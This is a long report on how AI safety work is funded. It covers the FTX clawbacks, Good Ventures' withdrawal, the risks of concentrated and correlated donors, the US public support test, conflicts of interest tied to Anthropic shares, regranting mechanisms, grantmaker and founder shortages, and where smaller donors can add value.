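Several of the recipients were central to AI safety. FTX paid the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, at least $6.5 million in 2022 and later asked a court for a subpoena to find out more, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, settled, and its American arm agreed to return all $22.5 million it had received in 2022, according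 to *Habryka's Quick takes*. Longterm Wiki puts the total for the American and British arms at $26.8 million. The law firm Mintz investigated and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud, according to *EV updates*.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs, had a harder time. It operates LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, and a conference campus in Berkeley. FTX had given it about $4 million in grants, and it had spent almost all of that by the time FTX went bankrupt. Lightcone offered roughly $700,000 to settle. FTX's estate refused and sued in May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Lightcone eventually returned around half of what it had received and spent another 15% on lawyers.

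Other large donors filled part of the gap, so organisations that had lost one large donor came to rely more on those that remained. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and invited affected grantees to apply, though it also raised its standards for new grants. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was also paying for the Effective Ventures settlement. Jaan Tallinn and the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023.

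FTX's collapse could have done much more damage, but the Future Fund had been open for less than nine months, so few organisations had come to depend on it for their core budgets. The collapse hurt most where people had hired staff or quit jobs because they had been promised a grant, or had spent money that they later had to repay. The demands for repayment were easier to defend than they may have seemed to recipients. FTX's customers had lost their savings, while the charities had at least been able to do some work with the money. And if courts could recover only very recent gifts, the owner of a failing company could give its money away instead of paying its creditors.

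Gifts of AI shares should be much safer from demands for repayment. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of shares that Anthropic staff had earned legitimately. A crash could still wipe out gifts that donors had promised but not yet made.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

A donor can also withdraw while still rich. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations in several areas. These included the welfare of shrimp, insects and wild animals, and support for the rationality community, a network of people around LessWrong who try to reason more clearly and took an early interest in AI risk. Good Ventures continued to fund most kinds of AI safety work.

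Lightcone again lost funding. Open Philanthropy had already begun to reduce its support in 2023, when it recommended $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects, according to its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023). After the 2024 decision, Good Ventures would not accept any further recommendation to fund Lightcone.

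Lightcone believes the decision had more to do with Moskovitz's reputation than with the quality of Lightcone's work, and says most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Lightcone was appealing for donations when it made this claim, but it had some evidence from Open Philanthropy itself. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people doing valuable work in its priority areas what had helped them get there, and compared their answers with each organisation's cost. LessWrong cost about $46 per "impact point", compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum.

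By late 2024 Lightcone estimated that it could count on about a sixth of its 2022 funding. FTX and Good Ventures had each provided roughly a third of that funding. The last third came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was now holding back half of each new grant to recover $1.29 million of the settlement money. Lightcone had already cut its annual spending from $8 million to about $3 million. It appealed to its readers and raised around $3.1 million over the next year, mostly from individuals. At the end of 2025 it warned that it would probably close if it couldn't raise $1.4 million for 2026.

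This was a milder shock than the FTX collapse because nobody had to repay money and some grantees got a final payment. Tuna and Moskovitz were also free to stop. They can't look closely at every field, and they have good reason to support fewer grantees when they get blamed for what those grantees do. But Lightcone survived partly because millions of people visit its website. A policy institute known only to a few hundred specialists would have struggled to raise $3 million from its readers.

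Some of Moskovitz's money may now reach Lightcone again. In 2026 he offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, the grantmaking platform that Habryka launched. The platform normally keeps 3% of the money it moves, and less for large funders, so its fee on his contribution would be at most about $150,000.

### Donors who own the same kinds of shares

Donors can lose money at the same time for unrelated reasons. In 2022, the two largest fortunes in effective altruism both shrank. Moskovitz's came mostly from Facebook, now Meta, whose shares fell by almost two-thirds that year, and Bankman-Fried lost his when FTX collapsed.

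In 2026 the risk these donors share is their financial stake in AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely a stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff and founders hold Anthropic shares. Older funders have invested in AI too. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, announced in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures. How much most of them still own isn't public.

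Suppose a safety institute spends $2 million a year and gets 80% of it from one donor, whose fortune is in AI shares. The donor gives away a fixed percentage of that fortune each year. The table shows what happens if the shares lose half their value, first with the institute's other donors unaffected and then with their giving down 30%.

| | Before the fall | Other donors unaffected | Other donors give 30% less |
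|---|---|---|---|
| Main donor | $1.6 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Other donors | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.28 million |
| **Total** | **$2 million** | **$1.2 million** | **$1.08 million** |
| Loss | | 40% | 46% |

To keep spending $2 million for another year, the institute would need $800,000 to $920,000 in reserves, or about five months of its budget.

Replacing the main donor with eight smaller ones wouldn't help if all eight owned the same shares, because their gifts would halve together and the institute would still lose 40% of its budget. But eight donors would offer a lot of protection against unrelated setbacks. If each donor has a one in ten chance of pulling out in a given year, an institute with one main donor has a 10% chance of losing at least 40% of its budget. With eight independent donors who each provide a tenth of the budget, at least four would have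 to leave in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.5%.

Donors can soften the effect of a fall in their wealth by giving away a larger share of what remains, or by basing their gifts on the average value of their fortune over three years. In the example, with averaging, the main donor's gift would fall from $1.6 million to $1.33 million in the first year, $1.07 million in the second and $0.8 million in the third. That would give the institute time to find other donors or to shrink by not replacing staff who leave.

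Owning AI shares also has an advantage for a safety donor, because if AI progresses faster than expected, share prices will probably rise, giving the donor more money just as safety work becomes more urgent. This hedge fails if share prices fall while the technology keeps improving, which could happen if a price war destroyed AI companies' profits without making their models less capable.

### When the main funder refuses

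Coefficient Giving will provide a little over half of AI safety funding in 2026, so a refusal from its staff matters more than one from any other funder. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal is weak evidence for her charge, since Coefficient's staff could instead doubt that protests work or fear that they will backfire.

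A group in this position needs a donor with different views. Transformer expects PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both want to stop the race to build more powerful systems, to get little of the money from Anthropic shares. If the OpenAI Foundation also declined to fund them, the other funders on Manifund's list would still have about $600 million to give in 2026, slightly more than the whole list gave in 2025. A refusal from Coefficient is therefore less final than it used to be. But most of those funders seek out their own grantees, and only some, notably Tallinn, have shown interest in campaigns to restrict AI.

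Funders can also influence which projects people propose. Habryka has said that Open Philanthropy discouraged Lightcone from building systems to help other donors make grants, by cutting funding for such work and through comments in conversation. He based this mostly on informal remarks by its staff and people close to them, and he thought it reasonable for Open Philanthropy to leave Tallinn to pay for tools that Tallinn used. Nobody can measure how often funders discourage proposals, because grants databases don't record ideas that researchers drop before applying.

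Donors sometimes object to a person more than to a project. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He kept a smaller grant it had already paid. The fund's organisers also say they don't want to work with anyone who spreads messages advocating violence. Most donors would feel free to refuse someone whose views appal them, so researchers in a field with few donors have to consider how each one will react to what they say in public.

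### The case for concentration

A large funder can afford specialists. Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, so an interpretability researcher can usually expect someone who knows the field to read their proposal. If Coefficient were split into five organisations, they would all still be spending Tuna and Moskovitz's money, and each would need its own experts to investigate many of the same groups.

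Relying on one funder also saves grantees a lot of time. An institute that needs $2 million could get it from one donor or from 100 donors giving $20,000 each. If each relationship takes ten hours a year, 100 donors would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one employee's working year. Lightcone's appeal for 2026 ran to nearly 15,000 words, and its staff could presumably have spent less time writing it if they had still had a large institutional funder.

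Open competitions also take up a lot of applicants' time. The Future Fund's open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund gave $27 million to 69 of them. If each application took ten hours, the applicants together spent over eight years of full-time work, almost all of it on proposals that weren't funded. The fund's staff concluded that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour of staff time as the open call.

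Having fewer funders can also prevent harm. Some AI safety projects could make matters worse, for instance by publishing a method that helps someone misuse a model. If each funder had a 10% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, and funders judged independently, the chance that at least one would approve it would rise from 10% with one funder to 41% with five (1 - 0.9^5).

The same arithmetic favours having several funders when the project is good. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that five will all reject it is only 0.2%. But funders read the same forums and talk to one another, so their mistakes overlap, and adding funders makes less difference in both cases than the arithmetic suggests. Having more funders is most useful for work that does little damage if it fails, such as theoretical research, and riskier for work that can't be undone.

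### The US public support test

American tax law gives many charities a separate reason to find more donors. A charity funded by donations normally has to show that the public supports it, or the IRS will treat it as a private foundation. Under the usual test, at least a third of the charity's total support over five years must count as public, and gifts from any one donor count as public only up to 2% of that total. Close relatives count as one donor. Grants from governments and from most other publicly supported charities generally count in full.

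Suppose that an institute receives $10 million over five years. The most it can count from any one donor is $200,000.

| Source of the $10 million | Counts as public support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million from one donor, $2 million from small donors | $2.2 million (22%) | Below a third, but may pass a fallback test |
| $8 million from one donor, $1 million each from two others | $0.6 million (6%) | Fails |
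| $6.5 million from one donor, $3.5 million from small donors | $3.7 million (37%) | Passes |
| $8 million from a publicly supported charity, $2 million from small donors | $10 million (100%) | Passes |

The fallback test requires at least 10% public support. The institute must also convince the IRS that it is set up to attract money from the public, for example by running regular appeals and having a board that represents more than its main donor.

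One donor can provide up to about 69% of an institute's support without pushing its public support below a third, if everyone else gives less than the 2% limit. If all the donors exceed the limit, the institute needs at least 17 of them to reach a third. New organisations have five years before the test applies, and a charity can sometimes exclude a large, unexpected gift from the calculation. A charity normally loses its public charity status only after failing the test two years in a row.

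A charity that becomes a private foundation pays tax on its investment income, and its donors face lower limits on their tax deductions. Other foundations have to supervise their grants to it more closely. The change would hurt an AI policy group most, because public charities may do a limited amount of lobbying, while private foundations pay a heavy tax on money they spend on it.

The test is a poor measure of how much a charity depends on one person. An institute funded by five unrelated private foundations would fail it, but one funded entirely from a single Anthropic employee's donor-advised fund could pass easily, because these funds are usually run by public charities and their grants can count in full as public support. The IRS said in 2017 that it was considering treating such grants as gifts from the person who advised them, which would stop the second institute from passing this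 way.

### Judging the companies behind the money

Safety groups often examine the companies whose shares their donors own. METR, for instance, is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and its findings can embarrass the companies that made the models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. It says the reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic.

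Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of the policy, raised the difficulty that Anthropic employees, many of whom have friends in AI safety, could be a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit given Anthropic shares can avoid a direct interest in the company by selling them at once. Its hope of another gift next year is a harder problem, because a critical report might put that gift at risk even if nobody at Anthropic complained.

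Some critics expect the bias to affect who gets grants. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down, an argument critics consider convenient for Anthropic. He may well be right about which approaches companies will adopt. But outsiders can't easily tell whether donors who own AI shares prefer such work because it is effective or because it doesn't threaten their wealth.

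Refusing donations from AI company staff has drawbacks too, because they know the technology and may be better than most donors at recognising useful research. Alternative funders also have ties to AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz, for example, invested early in Anthropic. Giving through a pooled fund helps somewhat, because the donor no longer chooses the grantees.

Coefficient reduces its conflicts of interest by donating its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. It announced this policy in October 2026 to avoid having a financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants might affect. A malaria charity is a sensible recipient because it has no role in AI policy. The policy doesn't cover Tuna and Moskovitz's older stake in Anthropic, which they moved to an unnamed nonprofit, and it can't remove personal connections such as Karnofsky's marriage to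 Anthropic's president.

The Astralis Foundation is stricter about donors. According to Manifund, it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. This should make its grantees more credible when they advise European or Asian officials on regulating those companies. It also means turning down the people likely to provide most of the new AI safety money from Anthropic. The rule as Manifund describes it doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, so some wealth from AI companies could still reach the foundation.

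Disclosing funding is an easier response. When Transformer reported on where Anthropic's money might go, it told readers that Coefficient was its main funder and that Longview and Kaufman had given to its publisher. Disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias, but the publication still depends on its donors.

### Schemes that share out decisions

Several funders have tried to give more people a say in who gets grants. Most of these schemes have added far more decision-makers than donors.

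| Scheme | Who chooses the grants | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund regranting, 2022 | Over 100 regrantors | FTX's founders |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | Twelve recommenders | Tallinn (54%) and Moskovitz (46%) |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Fifteen evaluators | Tallinn, Moskovitz and several others |
| Astralis Foundation | The foundation | Well over a dozen donors |

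The Future Fund's programme gave each regrantor a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors looked for promising projects among people they knew, and the fund's staff checked the grants for risks and conflicts of interest, usually approving them within 72 hours. By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made 168 grants totalling $31 million. Effective altruism had probably never shared funding decisions so widely, but this gave no protection when FTX failed, because the regrantors' money all came from the same fortune.

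The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process. Each recommender studies the applications and estimates how valuable the first dollars given to each organisation would be, and how quickly that value would fall as the organisation received more. Software then allocates each recommender's share of the money in small amounts, each going to the organisation where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders meet to discuss the results and can revise their estimates. The funders set each recommender's weight and make the final decision on what they pay.

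The method suits a field where experts disagree. If one recommender thinks an unusual project is excellent and the others see no value in it, the project can still get money from that recommender's share, whereas a committee that voted would probably turn it down.

The fund also has about 40 speculators, who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants between rounds. Together they control about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. They also influence which applicants the main rounds consider, because a speculation grant guarantees that an applicant can enter the next one, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. An applicant can therefore seek support from any of the speculators, but usually needs it from at least one.

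The 2026 round showed that the process can be difficult to run. The fund divided the round into three tracks: Main, Freedom and Fairness. The organisers had expected the Freedom track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but its evaluators recommended $31.22 million in grants. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the rounds, said that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had not forwarded some of their recommendations. The company had asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, and later had to clarify that the panel had no veto.

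Using many recommenders doesn't guarantee independent judgments either. About half of the fund's recommenders have typically had to stand aside when Lightcone applied, because they were friends with its staff. The rule prevents favouritism, but Lightcone believes it receives less money as a result. The number of people who had to stand aside also suggests that the fund draws its recommenders from a small circle.

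Lightcone Commons has redesigned the S-process to take less of everyone's time, and hopes to run a round every month. Its evaluators include Habryka, the blogger Scott Alexander, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of more powerful AI. Some invited people can also make a grant to a project immediately, and the next round repays them from the first money it allocates to that project. Lightcone Commons might be more sympathetic to a campaign that Coefficient had rejected.

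The platform may also bring in money from more donors, but it no longer publishes what each of its main donors gives. Tallinn and Moskovitz offered about $15 million of the $24 million listed at the launch, or more than 60%. If the first round distributes $45 million, their share would be a third if they gave only what they first offered, and 80% if they covered the whole increase. An organisation that wins a grant there therefore can't tell how far it has reduced its dependence on the two of them.

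## Is money still what limits AI safety work, and what can a smaller donor add?

Money no longer seems to be the main limit on well-known AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, will more than double its AI safety giving in 2026 and says it is short of staff and of people to fund. Money still limits newcomers who need a few thousand dollars to get started, and groups whose work the large funders avoid. A smaller donor can probably add most by funding these newcomers and groups.

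### Three possible limits

If money is the limit, funders turn down projects they would like to support. This happened at the end of 2022, soon after FTX collapsed, when the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants, raised its standard because less money was available. Bergal (2023) estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. Applications also rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

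If AI safety work is limited by a shortage of people able to do it, funders have money left over and look for applicants, while charities leave jobs empty or fill them with much weaker candidates. Extra donations then mostly raise salaries.

If grantmaking capacity is the limit, good applications wait for months or never get a proper reading, and money donors have already promised goes unspent. Hiring more grantmakers would then help more than finding another donor.

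All three limits can apply at once to different groups. They also affect one another. A funder with plenty of money can offer salaries that attract staff from AI companies and hire more grantmakers, though both take time.

### How much each grantmaker has to place

Manifund estimates how many full-time-equivalent staff each funder has for AI safety. Dividing a funder's expected giving in 2026 by that number gives the amount each person has to give away.

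| Funder | AI safety staff | Money per person, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 | $83 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | $40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 2 | $23 million |
| Coefficient Giving | 75 | $13 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | 18 | $11 million |
| BlueDot Impact | 1 | $11 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | $10 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 11 | $9 million |
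| Astralis Foundation | 12 | $8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10 | $6 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 2 | $5 million |
| Manifund | 2 | $4 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | $4 million |
| **All 13** | **140** | **$13 million** |

The staff counts are rough. Coefficient's 75 includes a share of the people who work on operations, communications and partnerships. Only 43 people are on its AI-focused grant teams, and each has to place about $23 million. The OpenAI Foundation's three are the people it has publicly named in AI resilience, one of whom runs the work on biological threats. It was advertising two more resilience jobs in November, and filling them would lower the figure to $50 million per person. Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also rely on part-time evaluators who aren't in the table, so the table overstates their staff's workload.

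Staff who each handle a large amount of money aren't necessarily overloaded, because a $20 million grant takes far less than 100 times as long to investigate as a $200,000 one. Coefficient Giving's published AI and catastrophic-risk grants averaged $1.8 million in 2025 and $3.3 million in the first ten months of 2026, and its list leaves out some of the largest. It has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the lead investigator.

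Larger grants help the same staff give away more money, but they make small grants look like a poor use of staff time. Someone who gives away $13 million a year has to give away about $58,000 every working day. At that pace, a $25,000 application would get less than half a day, including interviews, checks and paperwork.

Coefficient said in a September 2026 post on scaling its work that staff time is the main thing holding it back. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted in May, described dozens of philanthropists who hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and said that most of the money was waiting on a tiny number of advisers. That post was meant to recruit grantmakers, so there was a reason to stress the shortage. By mid-October Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles, which could mean that it had filled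 them or that it couldn't absorb new staff any faster.

### What a low acceptance rate shows

One test of unmet demand is a funding round open to anyone. The team behind *We’re building grantmaking.ai* wanted a public database of AI safety projects, because outsiders can't tell whether a project already has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000. Its first round, which ended in July 2026, gave away $1 million from a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi. Manifund reports the results:

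- 581 applications arrived.
- Reviewers screened out 143 of them.
- Reviewers endorsed 91.
- The round funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,300.

The acceptance rate was just under 6%, but this is weak evidence that hundreds of good projects went without money. Applications take little effort to write, so people with weak ideas apply too, and people with strong ones apply to several funders. The number of applications also tends to grow with the money on offer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for the first round of its £27 million Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5%, although it had far more money than grantmaking.ai.

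Funders also refuse projects for reasons that more money wouldn't fix. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grant programme, which supports many kinds of project, funded 42 of 654 applicants. The organisers lacked money for some of the rest. They turned down others because they couldn't evaluate the proposals in enough depth, had conflicts of interest, or found that a good idea didn't fit what they wanted to fund.

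The 58 projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but didn't fund are better evidence of a shortage, though a small one. Funding them all at the average grant size would have taken another $1.8 million, about 0.1% of what the main funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Some of the projects may have found money elsewhere, since Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Reviewers also might not have funded every project they endorsed, even with more money.

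Applicants for small grants can also go to BlueDot, which gets much of its money from Coefficient and decides on project grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. By funding BlueDot, Coefficient can support hundreds of people without its own staff reading their applications.

### The shortage of founders

Coefficient says there are more promising AI safety projects than people to work on them. It has encouraged grantees to ask for larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for staff. On 9 September 2026 it began looking for people to start new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls talented people "the bottleneck to progress", and offers founders three levels of funding:

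| Stage | Funding |
|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more |

Coefficient also pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, and is setting up a network of talent scouts, which suggests that it has too few strong founders to fund. But it expects to keep turning down good proposals so that its staff can concentrate on the most important ones. A founder with a good but less urgent idea might therefore still lack money.

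Lowe Lundin, who heads the new Transformative AI Fund, thinks the field is short of organisations. Fellowships and courses train many people, but few programmes help them start organisations that could employ others. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) argues that more people would become founders if they didn't have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. Whether a pilot project runs often depends on a first grant of $25,000, which is an eighth of Project Tailwind's minimum.

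These accounts differ partly because each funder is promoting something. Coefficient stressed the need for grantmakers when it was hiring them and for founders when it was recruiting them, while Lundin was raising money for a fund that makes small early grants. The funders' spending is better evidence than their statements. Coefficient is paying to find founders and giving its existing grantees much more money, so money is probably not what limits the groups it already knows and likes.

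### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

From 2017, many people who wanted a small grant applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its managers announced that they were closing it on 11 August 2026, the same day its successor launched, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The fund had already shrunk from 100–200 grants a year until 2024 to only 20 in 2025.

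The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, and Caleb Parikh, who led it, gives reasons other than a lack of money in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Other funders now run large programmes for the technical research, career changes and policy work that few grantmakers supported in 2017. The fund's managers also thought they could do more good through other work, such as Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

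Legal and reputational problems also made the work less attractive. Many of the grants that excited Parikh most went to individuals or companies, or to projects close to policy and advocacy. These grants took disproportionate time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. He found that he was limiting which grants he would consider in order to meet the centre's needs. He thought the centre's caution was reasonable, but didn't want to work that way.

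Parikh also doubts that a shortage of time to evaluate applications is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field needs to get better at noticing important ideas that others have missed, and that full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this. His fund therefore relied on researchers and organisers who made grants on the side. The Transformative AI Fund is trying the opposite, with a full-time head.

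The managers are sending about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund, which had published no grants by 1 November. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity can't apply its evaluation of the old fund to a new team with a different remit. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. An ordinary donor who wants an expert to choose AI safety grants therefore has fewer tested options just as the field is growing fastest.

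### Would a large funder have paid anyway?

Before FTX collapsed, Benjamin Todd argued that small donors could still do about as much good per dollar as billionaires. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy also supported. If Open Philanthropy doesn't change its own grant, the centre has another $1,000, which should do about as much good as the last $1,000 it received. If Open Philanthropy gives $1,000 less, it can spend that money on its next-best grant. Either way, the gift does roughly as much good as an extra $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's spending.

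A critic replied that both halves of the argument could fail. A research group that has already hired everyone worth hiring may have little use for another $1,000. If Open Philanthropy would have paid anyway, the gift only saves it money it may not spend for years. At the time, Open Philanthropy was granting less than 2% of its endowment a year, which suggested it couldn't find enough good projects.

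Todd answered that an organisation can almost always find a use for 1% more money, and that the returns to extra money fall gradually across a whole community even if they drop sharply at one organisation. The critic accepted this for global health but not for fields that spend most of their money on salaries.

The objection is stronger for AI safety in 2026 than it was then. If staff time limits Coefficient's grants, it won't quickly put $1,000 saved on one grant into another. A $5,000 gift to a group that Coefficient is urging to expand may therefore achieve very little.

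Donors to GiveWell have had a similar argument since Coefficient promised it $1 billion. One commenter on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* thought the grant freed other donors to support different parts of global health for a year. Another objected that this assumed GiveWell would give away the same amount no matter how much it received.

A small donor's dollar can do more than a large funder's last dollar when the large funder is holding back for a reason unrelated to the charity's work. One such reason is the US public support test. Under the usual test, a main donor can provide only about 69% of a charity's money, so each extra dollar from small donors lets the charity accept about $2.19 more from the main donor. A $5,000 gift could bring in about $11,000 more, but only if the main donor wants to give it and the limit is what stops them.

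The head of one small organisation welcomed Todd's argument and said that talk of the movement's billions had made fundraising harder, because donors wrongly assumed that every group already had enough money.

### Where smaller donors have an advantage

A gift of $5,000 could more than cover one of BlueDot's project grants, which average about $3,000. A gift of $100,000 could fund four pilots at $25,000 each, or pay a researcher earning $150,000 a year for eight months. These sums are tiny compared with Coefficient's budget, but a first grant can determine whether a project happens at all.

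Smaller donors can spend more time on each dollar. Todd suggested that people who give $200,000 to $2 million a year should specialise in one area and spend one or two days a month on research. Someone giving $200,000 would then spend a day on every $8,000 to $17,000, while Coefficient's staff spend a day on every $58,000. Someone giving $2 million would have to spend much more time on research to keep that advantage.

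A donor who knows a researcher personally can fund her to finish a project without the legal work that burdened the Long-Term Future Fund. In the United States, though, the donor usually gets no tax deduction for a gift made directly to a person.

Knowing the people involved also helps when funding very early projects. Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside AI models as they train, got its first funding in late 2023 through Manifund, where four regrantors gave a total of $143,200. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had previously mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, so he had more to go on than a written proposal. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson credits the money with speeding up the research by months. He works for Manifund and calls his assessments low-confidence, and because he reviewed the platform's best grants, we can't tell from his review how many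 others failed.

Most donors don't know the people starting a group that could become the next Timaeus. Lundin warns that people who give alone tend to support whatever is easiest to find, which is often what needs their money least. A fund sees thousands of applications and can vet and pay out a small grant more cheaply than an individual donor can. Lundin has a fund to promote, but he accepts that some well-connected donors can do better by themselves. For someone with $5,000 and no contacts in the field, a fund that makes small grants is probably the better choice.

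Smaller donors have a different kind of advantage in political giving. US law sets the same limit for every individual on how much they can give directly to a federal candidate. If the limit were $3,500, a billionaire couple could give a candidate $7,000, while 200 engineers could give $700,000. Charities and foundations can't give to candidates at all. Rich donors can still spend as much as they like through groups that campaign independently, so small donors matter most for the money that candidates control themselves.

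Smaller donors can also pay for work that large funders avoid, such as campaigns like PauseAI's. A $100,000 gift to such a group is unlikely to replace a grant that Coefficient would have made, and may make the group less dependent on its few large donors. But funders sometimes refuse a project because they know something discouraging about it, so a donor should find out why others refused before giving.

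### Giving before Anthropic's money arrives

Kaufman (2025) argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that donors who share the views of Anthropic's staff should give sooner. He and his wife usually give half of their income, but in December 2025 he was thinking of using savings to give more. He reasoned that if Anthropic's employees were about to donate billions, the charities he liked might soon be short of capacity instead of money.

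In his example, a donor has $200,000 for a charity that expects $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year.

| | Charity's income this year | Charity's income next year |
|---|---|---|
| Give all $200,000 now | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| Give $100,000 each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |

The second $100,000 raises the charity's income by 9% if the donor gives it now, but by only 1% if she waits. If a 1% increase does the same amount of good in either year, the money does about nine times as much good now, so her savings would have to grow almost ninefold within a year for waiting to be as good. Kaufman has found that expanding a programme takes time, so he thinks the best early gifts help a charity prepare to use more money later.

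The argument depends on the later money arriving. If other donors gave the charity $1 million in each of the two years, splitting the $200,000 evenly would be slightly better than giving it all at once. Kaufman named three ways the later money might not arrive: Anthropic could fail, its stock-market listing could take years, or employees could support other causes. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so the second risk has mostly gone, although most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their stock until spring 2027.

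The benefit of giving early also depends on how much funding grows. If other donors gave the same as before, AI safety funding in 2028 would be 1.2 times its 2026 level in the low case for Anthropic's donations and 8.7 times in the high case. By Kaufman's reasoning, a dollar given in 2026 would therefore do 1.2 to 8.7 times as much good as one given in 2028. In the low case, a donor could do about as much good by investing the money at an ordinary return of 10% a year and giving it in 2028.

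Large funders are already acting on the same idea. Coefficient Giving says that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. The more it brings its own grants forward, the less unusual 2026 will be compared with later years, and the less a small donor gains by hurrying. Giving early also does little good if the charity can't use the money to hire anyone until next year.

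The argument doesn't apply to groups that Anthropic's donors are unlikely to support. PauseAI, for example, has no reason to expect ten times as much money next year, so a supporter who gives all her savings at once could leave it with a funding gap later that no other donor fills.
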